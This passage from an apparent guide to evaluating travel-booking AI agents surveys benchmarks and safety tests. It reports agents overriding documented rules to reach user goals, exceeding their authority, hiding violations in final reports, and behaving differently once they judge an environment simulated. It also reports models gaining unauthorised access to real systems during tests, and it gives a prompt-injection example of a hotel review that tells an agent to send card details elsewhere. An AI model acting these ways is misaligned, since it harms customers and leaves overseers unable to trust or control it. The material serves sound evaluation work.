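Developers need to handle these two kinds of change differently. Fares will change during customers' bookings, so a good test includes such changes on purpose. Changes between test dates make old and new scores hard to compare, so a good test limits them or at least records them.

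### Frozen copies, live sites and simulations

Benchmarks can freeze a website in two ways. Mind2Web stores recorded pages. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out that these limit the agent to the route a person took. WebArena hosts working sites that the agent can explore and alter. Full replicas of modern sites are so hard to build that benchmarks of this kind cover few of them. WebArena has four, according to *WebForge* (2026). Neither kind of copy changes unless the agent changes it.

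On a live site, the agent sees current prices and layouts, but evaluators can't restore an earlier version of a page to repeat a test. The third design is a simulation with a clock, where the sites or apps are invented and events such as a price rise happen whether or not the agent acts.

| Design | What testers can repeat | What is realistic | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | The same pages and data in every trial | The site as it was on the day of copying | The copy falls behind the real site |
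| Live site | The wording of the task | Current pages, prices and pop-ups | Dates expire, pages move and sites block automated visitors |
| Simulation with a clock | The same starting state and the same scripted events | The need to notice events and react in time | The script's timing may not match real life, and its author can make mistakes |

Even a simulation with a fixed script doesn't repeat exactly. An agent that thinks for longer on its second trial will be at a different point in its work when a scripted event, such as a price rise, occurs.

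### How tests on live sites age

WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, was for a while the usual benchmark for announcing a new web agent. By early 2025, the reported success rates of some agents were close to 90%. Xue and colleagues doubted that the agents were that good, so they built a trivial agent that typed a query into Google, clicked on a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

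They then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They sorted the tasks by the number of steps a person needs: up to five for an easy task and at least eleven for a hard one. For their main results, at least two people judged every trial. OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use both had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager. On the new tasks, Operator succeeded on 61% and Browser Use on 30%.

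Changing websites explain little of that fall. The new tasks are harder, since the trivial agent solved only 22% of a sample of them. In the main trials, agents also started on the right site and were instructed not to use Google. The grading was stricter too. WebVoyager's automatic grader, run with GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 74% of trials, and it often erred by accepting an agent's false account of what it had done. The comparison is therefore good evidence that WebVoyager scores were inflated, but it provides little evidence about how well agents cope with change. Agents have improved a great deal since. By July 2026, Steel.dev, which collects leaderboard results, listed a Browser Use agent at 97% on Online-Mind2Web.

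Change between test dates is easier to see in the tasks themselves. *WebForge* cites a check in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from the same benchmark and found that 47% either were impossible or had an outdated recorded solution. Their figure is probably higher partly because more time had passed and partly because they also counted tasks that an agent could still complete in a different way.

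Travel tasks expire especially fast because they contain dates. An agent can't find a hotel room for a date that has passed, so testers have to change such tasks or drop them. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved expired flight and hotel dates into the future and tested all its models in the same period. Dropping the expired tasks instead can change a score by several points. If a team drops 43 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, an agent that solves 540 of the remaining 600 scores 90%, but those 540 are 84% of the original set. New dates can also make a task easier or harder, since a cheap room in Lisbon is easier to find in February than in August. An old score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of tasks, the dates used and the day of the test.

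Even finished work can lose marks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, tested agents on 77 everyday requests, including shopping and travel planning. Their grader checks an agent's claims against the current version of the web pages it cites. They saved one set of results and graded it three times:

| When the grader ran | Average score |
|---|---|
| Soon after the trials | 69.0% |
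| 20 days later | 63.0% |
| 30 days later | 61.4% |

The agents' work was identical each time, so the lost points came almost entirely from prices, review counts and other details that had changed online. When Huang and colleagues did new runs of three agents 30 days apart and graded each run promptly, scores showed no general decline and the agents' ranking stayed the same. A developer comparing two travel agents on live sites should therefore run both within the same few days, grade each run immediately, and save the pages the agents saw.

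None of this measures whether an agent still works after a site is redesigned. *TimeWarp* (2026) explains that live sites are poorly suited to testing this because redesigns are infrequent, the content changes along with the layout, and anti-bot checks interfere. A developer can measure the effect of a redesign more cleanly by running the same tasks on two frozen copies of a site, one with the old checkout page and one with the new.

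### A clock that runs while the model thinks

Another limitation of frozen copies is that the environment pauses while the agent works. In τ-bench and SWE-bench, an agent can think for ten minutes and nothing will have changed. *ARE* (2025) presents Agents Research Environments, a platform from Meta that removes this pause. Meta used it to build Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools for operating them.

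One example scenario involves a streaming password:

1. A user asks the agent to get the family's password from the user's mother. The clock starts.
2. The agent writes to the mother in a chat app and reports back. The clock stops until the user's next message.
3. The user asks the agent to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking for a reply in the chat app.
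4. Meanwhile the mother replies by email. The harness adds a notification to the model's context before its next step.
5. The agent stops searching the chats, opens the email and forwards the password.

The simulation's clock advances while the model generates text, so if the model thinks for 40 seconds, its next action happens 40 seconds later in the simulation. Testers can instead pause the simulation during a response and then move the clock forward by a simulated thinking time, which keeps outages and rate limits from distorting the timing. An agent with nothing to do can call a waiting tool, which makes the simulation jump from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes.

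A scenario's author can schedule an event for a fixed time or tie it to another event, for example a reply one minute after the agent's message. An event may also need several others to happen first. Conditional events wait until something is true. For example, a ride is cancelled only if the agent has booked one. Validation events stop the trial if the agent misses a milestone, such as booking a ride within 30 seconds of the request.

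The author also chooses which events trigger notifications. At the lowest setting, the agent is notified only when the user contacts it. Gaia2 uses the middle setting, which adds notifications for emails, messages and calendar events. The agent has to check for any other change itself, as it would on most booking sites.

### How Gaia2 grades a trial

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, separate actions that only read information from "write" actions, which change something. The agent can read as much as it likes. A program called the verifier compares its write actions with a list that human annotators prepared, and makes four checks:

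- **Consistency:** the agent used the expected tools the expected number of times, with the right details. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email.
- **Causality:** the agent did things in the right order where one depended on another.
- **Timing:** actions with a deadline fell within an allowed window.
- **Completeness:** the agent carried out every action on the list.

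Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on 450 trajectories. The verifier agreed with the labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the trajectories it passed were correct. A language model judging alone agreed with the labels on 72%, and only 53% of the trajectories it passed were correct.

The verifier is stricter than a check of the final state. An agent that booked the wrong cab, cancelled it and booked the right one would presumably fail, because it made more bookings than the annotator listed. That strictness suits payments, where a mistaken charge can cost money even after a refund, but it would be excessive for an agent revising a draft itinerary.

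### Results by ability

Gaia2 has 800 basic scenarios that test five abilities. It reuses 160 of them, with added difficulties, for each of two more abilities, for a total of 1,120. Froger and colleagues ran models from 2025 three times each in one simple harness. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from 30 September 2025, so scores for later models must come from other papers. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for five newer models on the 800 basic scenarios in three widely used harnesses. The last column below shows the best overall combination, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code.

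| Ability | What the agent must do | GPT-5, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69% | 62% | 39% | 82% |
| Search | Find and combine facts | 80% | 61% | 58% | 93% |
| Ambiguity | Ask about unclear or impossible requests | 52% | 27% | 18% | 74% |
| Adaptability | Change course when something happens | 40% | 42% | 18% | 38% |
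| Time | Act by a deadline | 0% | 9% | 7% | 28% |
| Noise | Cope with tool failures and distractions | 35% | 31% | 20% | Not run |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 18% | 33% | 20% | Not run |

The best average score across the five basic abilities rose from 48% for GPT-5 to 63% for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who saw only those averages would miss that the two abilities most closely tied to change, Adaptability and Time, remain the weakest. None of the 15 combinations of model and harness that Jung and colleagues tested scored above 38% on Adaptability or 34% on Time.

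The flat Adaptability scores may be partly due to the harness rather than the models. In one scenario that Jung and colleagues traced, four events arrived within 1.2 seconds. The first started a turn, and the other three waited in Claude Code's queue until the harness reached its next step. A model cannot react to an event such as a cancelled flight until the harness passes it on. The model with the highest overall score also depended on the harness, since a DeepSeek model led in each of the other two harnesses.

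Search and Execution are still useful for measuring consistency. *No Reset* (2026) gave three models five trials at each task. On Execution, GPT-5.4 solved 90% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 47% all five times (pass^5). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% and 67%, so the two models were 3 points apart on pass@5 and 20 points apart on pass^5. When GPT-5.4 worked through tasks one after another instead of starting each one fresh, the share it solved all five times fell from 47% to 34%. A travel company that keeps one session open for a whole day of requests should test its agent on consecutive tasks in a single session.

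### Slow reasoning and deadlines

GPT-5's 0% on Time is the most surprising figure in the table, because the same model had the highest overall score of those that Froger and colleagues tested. Extra reasoning helped it plan but also made it act too late. When they raised its reasoning effort from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 32% to 53% to 69%, while its Time score fell from 5% to 2% to 0%.

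To find out how much lateness mattered, they reran the Time scenarios without counting thinking time. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4's score without extended thinking rose from 8% to 27%. Slowness was therefore a large part of the problem. But GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios, so a faster version would still miss many deadlines. Some scenarios need several actions within a narrow window, and the harness allowed only one tool call at a time.

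A developer can run the same comparison. If the travel agent passes 50% of timed bookings normally and 80% when thinking takes no time, the developer should first try a faster model or lower reasoning effort. If it passes 50% either way, speed is not the main problem. Froger and colleagues suggest that future agents should think briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for difficult ones. A travel agent could compare itineraries slowly but pay quickly once the traveller has agreed to one.

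Busy servers can also delay an agent, so the developer should test through the service that customers will use and record how long each response took.

### Waiting for something that may never happen

Some travel requests require almost no action. A traveller might ask the agent to watch flights to Lisbon and tell her when one drops below $500. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as an email service and a stock-trading site. A server plays a scripted series of events over ten minutes, and the agent has to notice the right one.

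In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch and report. In another 42, it also has to do something, such as open each conversation to look for an attachment or apply for a job that appears. In the remaining 20, the event the agent is waiting for never happens, and the agent passes only if it never reports that the task is done.

Without those 20 tasks, an agent could cheat by always announcing success shortly before the ten minutes ran out, since a report counts at any point after the event. But an agent that only waits would pass all 20, so the developer needs to look at each group of tasks separately. With one set of tools, GPT-4o passed every task in which nothing happened but only 14% of those that required action.

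Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two tools for waiting. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The "wait for" tool checks the page's text every second and calls the model only when something new appears. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| | "Wait for" tool | Sleep tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, event never happens | 95% | 70% |
| Passed, watch and report | 92% | 76% |
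| Passed, watch and act | 50% | 60% |
| Passed, all tasks | 75% | 68% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time when successful | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |

With 100 tasks, the 7-point difference in overall success could be due to chance, but the fivefold difference in cost is too large for that. The agent with the sleep tool kept sleeping for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, and every check of the page cost money. It also sometimes gave up and reported that it had found nothing. When the researchers lengthened the tasks to 40 minutes, the gap grew. The agent then cost $4.65 per task and succeeded 56% of the time with the sleep tool, compared with $0.48 and 69% with the "wait for" tool. Watching a fare can take weeks, so for this job the waiting tool could matter more than a better model.

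The benchmark's target events arrive at random moments within the window, whereas real fares may follow patterns that an agent could learn. Its rule for events that never happen may not suit a travel company either. In those cases, an agent fails if it contacts the user at all, but a traveller whose holiday is approaching would probably want to hear that the fare never fell.

### One fare change in three designs

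Suppose a traveller wants a direct flight to Lisbon for under $700. The agent finds one for $640, and she approves it, but the fare rises to $720 before the agent pays. A careful agent would notice the new price and ask her again, rather than pay $720 when she had approved only $640.

| Design | What happens to the fare | Can the test detect a stale booking? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | It stays at $640 | No, because both agents book correctly |
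| Live site | It changes in a few trials, at unpredictable moments | Rarely, and only up to the payment page |
| Simulation with a clock | It rises to $720 after the agent selects the flight | Yes, in every trial that gets that far |

The careless agent earns a perfect score on the frozen copy. A tester could add a rule that raises the fare, but that would turn the copy into a simple simulation.

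A developer testing on the live site can't control when fares change. If fares change before payment in 2% of trials, a run of 200 trials will contain about four useful cases, and a rival agent will face a different four. The developer also has to stop the agent before it buys a real ticket, so the test can only check whether the agent notices the price on the last page before payment. Even that requires a saved record of the original and final prices.

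In the simulation, the developer can schedule the fare increase, but the timing affects what the test measures. If the fare rises 60 seconds after the trial starts, an agent that pays within 40 seconds never sees the change and passes because it is fast. If the fare rises right after the agent selects the flight, every agent has to deal with the change, so the test measures attention. Both versions are worth running, with separate scores. The test should not send a notification unless the real site does, since the agent would no longer have to notice the change on its own.

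The grader then compares the amount paid with the amount the traveller approved, and checks that any new approval came before the payment. The developer also needs a version in which the fare stays at $640. Otherwise an agent that asks for approval again before every payment would get full marks, even though customers would soon tire of the repeated requests.

Unless one of Gaia2's scenarios happens to match this test, the developer would probably have to build a small booking app on ARE or a similar platform. A few runs on the live site are still necessary afterwards, because the real checkout page may differ from the simulated one, for example by hiding the new price behind a pop-up or showing it in a different currency.

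## Adding safety requirements

The fare test checks one rule, that the agent must not pay more than the traveller approved. An agent that books travel must follow many other rules. The developer has to turn each safety requirement into something a grader can check, then find out which requirements existing benchmarks cover.

### Turning a duty into a test

"Handle payments safely" is too vague to test. It helps to list the agent's possible actions and sort them by permission.

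| Permission | Examples for the travel agent | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| May do | Search for flights, compare hotels, place a free hold on a fare | The agent finishes without needless questions |
| Must ask first | Pay, cancel a booking, accept a higher price | The traveller approved this particular action before it happened |
| Must never do | Send a passport number to a site that doesn't need it, change another customer's booking | The logs contain no such action, and other customers' records are unchanged |

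As with the fare, each rule needs one test case where it forbids an action and another where it allows the same action. Rules that require the agent to ask the traveller first also need a case where the traveller says no, because an agent might ask and then pay anyway.

A company's policy manual may contain hundreds of rules, and software can help convert them into tests. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) breaks regulations into small rules that a program can check against an agent's trajectory. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests from procedure manuals. It ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks, and none reached very high compliance. Weaker models tended to change records before reading any. Tasks taken from τ-bench seemed harder for every model even though their manuals were shorter, so a shorter manual does not guarantee an easier test.

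Scoring some duties takes judgement, such as the duty to explain a cancellation fee honestly. For safety scoring, Caban proposes that raters' agreement, corrected for chance, should be at least 0.70, and at least 0.80 when the score decides whether a product is released. The single model grader in the experiment described earlier reached 0.57, which is below both thresholds.

### Harm from users, attackers and the agent itself

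An agent can do harm because its user asks for it, because an attacker has planted instructions where the agent will read them, or because it is careless during an ordinary task. Good results on tests for one of these risks are weak evidence about the others, so a developer needs tests for all three.

AgentHarm covers plainly malicious requests, but a travel company will more often meet customers who ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to someone else's booking. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) includes such requests among its 555 customer-service tasks, which span nine areas of business, including travel. When a task has prohibitions, the grader can check that the agent never tried a forbidden tool, never used another person's identifiers and left unrelated records alone. A forbidden call counts as a failure even if the software rejects it.

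Across sixteen systems, agents passed these checks in 91.2% of trials with prohibitions but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of these trials, the agent avoided everything forbidden but failed the customer in some other way. On tasks without prohibitions, agents succeeded 82.1% of the time. The figures for trials with prohibitions combine refusals with other prohibitions, so they don't show how often agents refuse a bad request. The developer should calculate that separately and include users who claim to be in charge, since *Beyond Goodhart's Law* reports that appeals to authority were the social pressure that most reliably produced violations.

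Planting instructions in content that an agent reads is called prompt injection. For example, a hotel review might contain an instruction to send the guest's card details to an outside address. The benchmark WASP tests such attacks on GitLab and Reddit sites. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used WASP to compare ways of giving an agent a library of learned procedures, or skills. All the agents in the table ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

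| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Skills learned from successful runs (ASI) | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Skills stored with warnings about when they are unsafe (SkillHarness) | 85.0% | 2.5% |

The model was the same in every row, so a developer who lets an agent learn from experience has to repeat the safety tests as it learns. Task completion belongs beside the attack success rate because a weak agent can look safe. With SkillHarness, 1.2% of attacks on the model OpenCUA-7B succeeded, but the model completed only 21.4% of its tasks.

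A low attack success rate can also hide a high risk from repeated attempts. If a planted text works 2.5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. A published rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the attempts they allow and the judges they use. They found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) makes comparisons fair within one benchmark by running the same 264 attacks three times on two browser agents, each tested with two models.

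### Careless harm during ordinary work

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they can fully complete a task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacks a second signature. In each of its 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, a well-meaning employee gives the agent a task and leaves. The agent should do the permitted part, stop and report.

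The researchers put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to keep going until the work was done, plus up to six automated reminders when the agent stopped early. These are the average violation rates for 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

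| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Its usual reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal.

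The models varied so widely that the averages don't describe a typical one. Without pressure, six models broke rules stated in documents on 50% to 66% of tasks, while the other six did so on 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The benchmark could be very useful to a travel company choosing between open-weight models, but the test did not include the best closed models.

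In its tests, the company should also put each rule where the agent will find it in real use. If the refund policy is in a manual, a test that states it in the customer's request will be too easy. Copying the most important rules into the request is a simple fix to try, but Lee and colleagues tested it with one rule at a time, so it may not work with fifty. If the harness includes an instruction to keep going until the task is finished, the safety test has to include it too. Half of the extra violations occurred before any reminder arrived.

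### ST-WebAgentBench and completion under policy

A developer who wants a single benchmark with many kinds of rule can look at ST-WebAgentBench, which the method of Zhu and colleagues put on the travel agent's list to watch. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks, up from 222 tasks in an earlier version. The agent works on GitLab, an online shop's administration pages and SuiteCRM, which stores customer records. The rules fall into six types:

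| Type of rule | Number | A similar rule for the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| User consent | 322 | Ask before cancelling a booking |
| Boundary and scope | 1,120 | Stay out of other customers' records |
| Strict execution | 959 | Do not invent a missing passport number |
| Hierarchy | 152 | Keep to the employer's fare limit even if the traveller objects |
| Robustness and security | 386 | Ignore instructions hidden in a hotel description |
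| Error handling | 118 | Report that the payment page is down |

The hierarchy rules test conflicts. The organisation's policy comes first, then the user's preferences, then the instructions for the task.

The main score is completion under policy, the share of tasks that the agent finishes without breaking any rule:

completion under policy = (1 / T) × Σ Cₜ × [Vₜ = 0]

T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 if it didn't, and Vₜ is the number of violations in that task. The bracket equals 1 when there were no violations and 0 otherwise. Suppose the travel agent finishes 80 of 100 bookings but breaks a rule in 20 of those 80. Its completion rate is 80% and its completion under policy is 60%. An agent that refuses every booking scores zero, so the measure penalises excessive caution as well as breaking rules. To show which types of rule agents break, Levy and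 colleagues also report a risk ratio for each type, which is the number of violations divided by the number of rules of that type.

The three agents tested all ran on GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks. Their rate of completion under policy, which counts only tasks completed without breaking any rules, was 15.0%, less than two-thirds as high. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five. The overall completion rate barely changed, which suggests that the extra rules, rather than harder tasks, caused most of the fall.

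Even these figures were generous, because Levy and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked (pass@3), which is a poor standard for safety. The best agent finished only 5% of tasks without a violation in all three attempts. WebVoyager, the weakest agent, lost the smallest share of its successes to policy violations, probably because it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. It completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking policy.

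In the consent checks, the simulated user approves every request, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent respects a refusal. The grader could also reject a good question with unexpected wording, because it compares the agent's question with a template.

Chen and colleagues provide newer results from GPT-5.4-mini, on held-out tasks from two of the three applications:

| Agent and application | Completed | Completed under policy |
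|---|---|---|
| No learned skills, GitLab | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| No learned skills, SuiteCRM | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| No learned skills, overall | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| SkillHarness, overall | 38.9% | 31.3% |

No single mix of GitLab and SuiteCRM tasks would produce both overall figures for the agent without skills, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. If the figures for each application are right, the agent broke no rules in the GitLab tasks it completed, but broke at least one in three-quarters of the SuiteCRM tasks it completed. This may be because GitLab tasks have about eight rules each, while the main groups of SuiteCRM tasks average between 7 and 19. Whatever the reason, a good result in one application doesn't remove the need to test the agent in the one it will use. A small model's scores are also weak evidence of what the strongest agents can do now.

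Other software can also change the score. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) added a guard model that checked each proposed action and made the agent try again if the action seemed to break a rule. In a simulation of web tasks, the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. The guard blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke rules.

Completion under policy makes sense only if a permitted way to finish exists. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a good way to check, which is to give several models several tries at each task and see whether any finishes without exceeding its authority. With eight models and four tries each at 648 tasks, the average rate of such success was 33.7%, but 86% of the tasks had at least one. On another 35 tasks, agents finished only by exceeding their authority, so those tasks may have no permitted solution.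 *Unfinished-Bench* is designed so that every agent would score zero on completion under policy. The right measure there is how often the agent leaves the protected item alone, combined with a check that it did the permitted part of the work.

### The arithmetic of many rules

Some of the difficulty is simple multiplication. If an agent keeps each of six independent rules in 95% of trials, it keeps all six in:

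0.95⁶ = 74% of trials

If violations are independent, an agent must keep each of six safety rules in 99.1% of trials to keep all six in 95%. In practice, violations may cluster. An agent that keeps each rule in 95% of trials could keep all six in as many as 95% of trials, if the same trials break every rule, or as few as 70%, if each violation falls in a different trial. The developer should therefore count the fully compliant trials instead of multiplying the separate rates.

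A combined score also treats all violations alike. An agent that forgets to confirm a seat choice loses the same credit as one that sends a passport number to a stranger. It is better to report the "must never" rules separately and test them in many more trials. An agent that doesn't break such a rule in 100 trials could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3%. After 300 trials without a violation, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 100 violations a month for a company with 10,000 monthly bookings.

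### Why chat answers and single-agent tests are not enough

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to choose an action or judge one. This takes far fewer resources than testing an agent's behavior, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves.

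They note that a questionnaire states the relevant facts in a paragraph and offers a few possible answers. An agent may receive the same facts scattered among mostly irrelevant chat messages, emails and files, and has to work out for itself that a decision is needed. It can then take many different actions, see what happens and continue. The harness also changes how the model plans and reasons. A questionnaire might ask whether the travel agent should pay $720 when the traveller approved $640, and almost any model would answer no. During a booking, the two prices may be thirty steps apart, and nobody points out that they differ.

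Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. *Unfinished-Bench* offers some indirect support, since agents broke a rule far more often when they had to find it in a document than when the user stated it. Models also sometimes act against what they say. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Chat tests are still useful for checking whether a model knows a rule, since an agent is unlikely to reliably follow a rule it doesn't know.

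Tests of a single agent can mislead in a similar way once several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

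With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted well how its team would do on another.

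Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tended to stay within their own part of the job, so they tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing harms and fixing them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the recommender. Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

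The researchers tested only Claude models, and the sizes of the gaps probably depend on the tasks. But the same problem could arise in travel booking. Suppose one agent finds the fare, another gets the traveller's approval and a third pays. Each could do its step correctly without any of them comparing the price paid with the price approved. If the company divides its travel agent into several agents, it should rerun the safety tests on the whole team, with a grader that follows the booking from start to finish.

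### Legal duties and the gaps in benchmark coverage

Some safety requirements come from outside the company. The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models pose systemic risk, a status that depends mainly on the computing power used in training. These providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

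According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the code expects providers to identify risks, assess how likely and severe they are, reduce them, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Providers must repeat this process throughout the model's life, so a single benchmark run before launch is not enough. The assessment has to consider the model's capabilities, such as offensive hacking; its propensities, such as a tendency to break the law; and its affordances, which are the possibilities it gains from its tools and setting.

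Prandi and colleagues then checked how much of this list popular benchmarks cover. They had a language model label the capabilities and propensities tested by each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, after comparing its labels with experts' on a sample of 597. Most of the relevant questions concerned false statements or unreliable performance. Only five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, or whether it would collude with other AI systems.

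Caban overgeneralizes the finding to all public benchmarks. The six benchmarks analyzed all consist of questions and answers, such as MMLU's exam questions and BBQ's questions about social bias, and none tests an agent. A multiple-choice exam is unlikely to measure whether a system can copy itself. The analysis shows that a provider cannot meet these expectations with the familiar scores in launch announcements, but suitable tests may still exist.

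These duties fall on the model's provider, which is normally the company that developed the model rather than a travel company that rents it. A company that retrains a model heavily may take on some of these duties and should get legal advice. The travel company has its own obligations under the Act's rules for AI systems, which depend largely on what the system does, and under ordinary law on payments, consumer rights and personal data.

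The two companies therefore need different evidence. The model's provider can best test for dangerous general abilities, such as hacking or hiding actions from overseers. Only the travel company can test whether the finished agent asks before paying, because it chose the tools, the instructions and the level of access. It should read the provider's safety report when choosing a model, but it still needs to run its own tests.

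The travel company can still test whether its agent fails to report a mistake, which is a modest form of evading oversight. Lee and colleagues found that agents that broke a rule often did not disclose it in their final reports. A grader can compare the travel agent's last message with the logs and fail any trial in which the agent hides an unauthorised payment.

### Containing the test

A safety test gives an agent the chance to do harm, so the developer has to make sure any harm stays inside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless and also believes the incidents would not have happened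 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted behaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and set a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests. The faulty isolation also went unnoticed for months, since an incident from January came to light only in August.

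Containment should therefore be a criterion for choosing a benchmark. *Unfinished-Bench* runs in containers without internet access, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* uses invented customers and needs no live business system. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web send agents to live websites, where an agent could mistakenly submit a real form or contact a real hotel. That risk may be acceptable for searches, but not for a test that tempts the agent to misuse a card.

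The developer should also check the isolation before the first trial and after every change to the set-up. A script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the test should start only if the attempt fails. The agent should have only test cards and accounts that cannot affect real customers. Its instructions should list the systems it may use, but the environment has to enforce that list in case the agent ignores it.

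Some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. In such tests, the developer can restrict the agent to a short list of sites, block purchases and outgoing messages, and use a monitor that can stop the trial.

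An agent may behave differently in an isolated environment if it concludes that the environment isn't real. When Anthropic recreated one incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. For the travel agent, a reasonable compromise is to test payments, cancellations and planted instructions on an isolated site with realistic pages, and to use live sites only for searches that stop before the agent enters any personal details.

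## Testing agents that adapt to individual users

A travel-booking agent must follow the same safety rules for every customer, but customers' preferences differ, so the grader needs a separate correct answer for each one. A customer's past bookings give some evidence of what she wants, but only she knows other details, such as the day she wants to come home. For each missing detail, the agent has to decide whether to infer it or ask her.

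### Asking the user or standing in for her

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts personalisation benchmarks into two families. In interactive alignment benchmarks, the user stays involved and the agent has to find out her preferences over several turns. PrefDisco, for example, measures how efficiently the agent does this. In user-substitution benchmarks, the agent makes the choice the user would have made, without further input from her. This family includes travel-planning benchmarks such as TripTailor.

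Each family of benchmarks leaves out half of the travel agent's problem. One doesn't let the agent ask questions, so it can't show whether the agent knows when to ask. The other gives the agent no information about the customer, which makes any question about her preferences reasonable. General memory benchmarks such as LongMemEval don't solve this, since an agent may recall that a customer likes aisle seats and still book her a window seat.

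PEToolBench is an early user-substitution benchmark for tool use, and Zhu and colleagues list it among those to watch for the travel agent. In *PEToolLLM*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 7,454 real tools and grouped those that do the same job. They gave each simulated user a preference for tools with certain qualities, such as working well with other services, and a language model wrote a history of tool calls that fit that preference. The test request calls for a preferred tool that isn't in the history, so the model being tested has to recognise a pattern instead of repeating an earlier choice.

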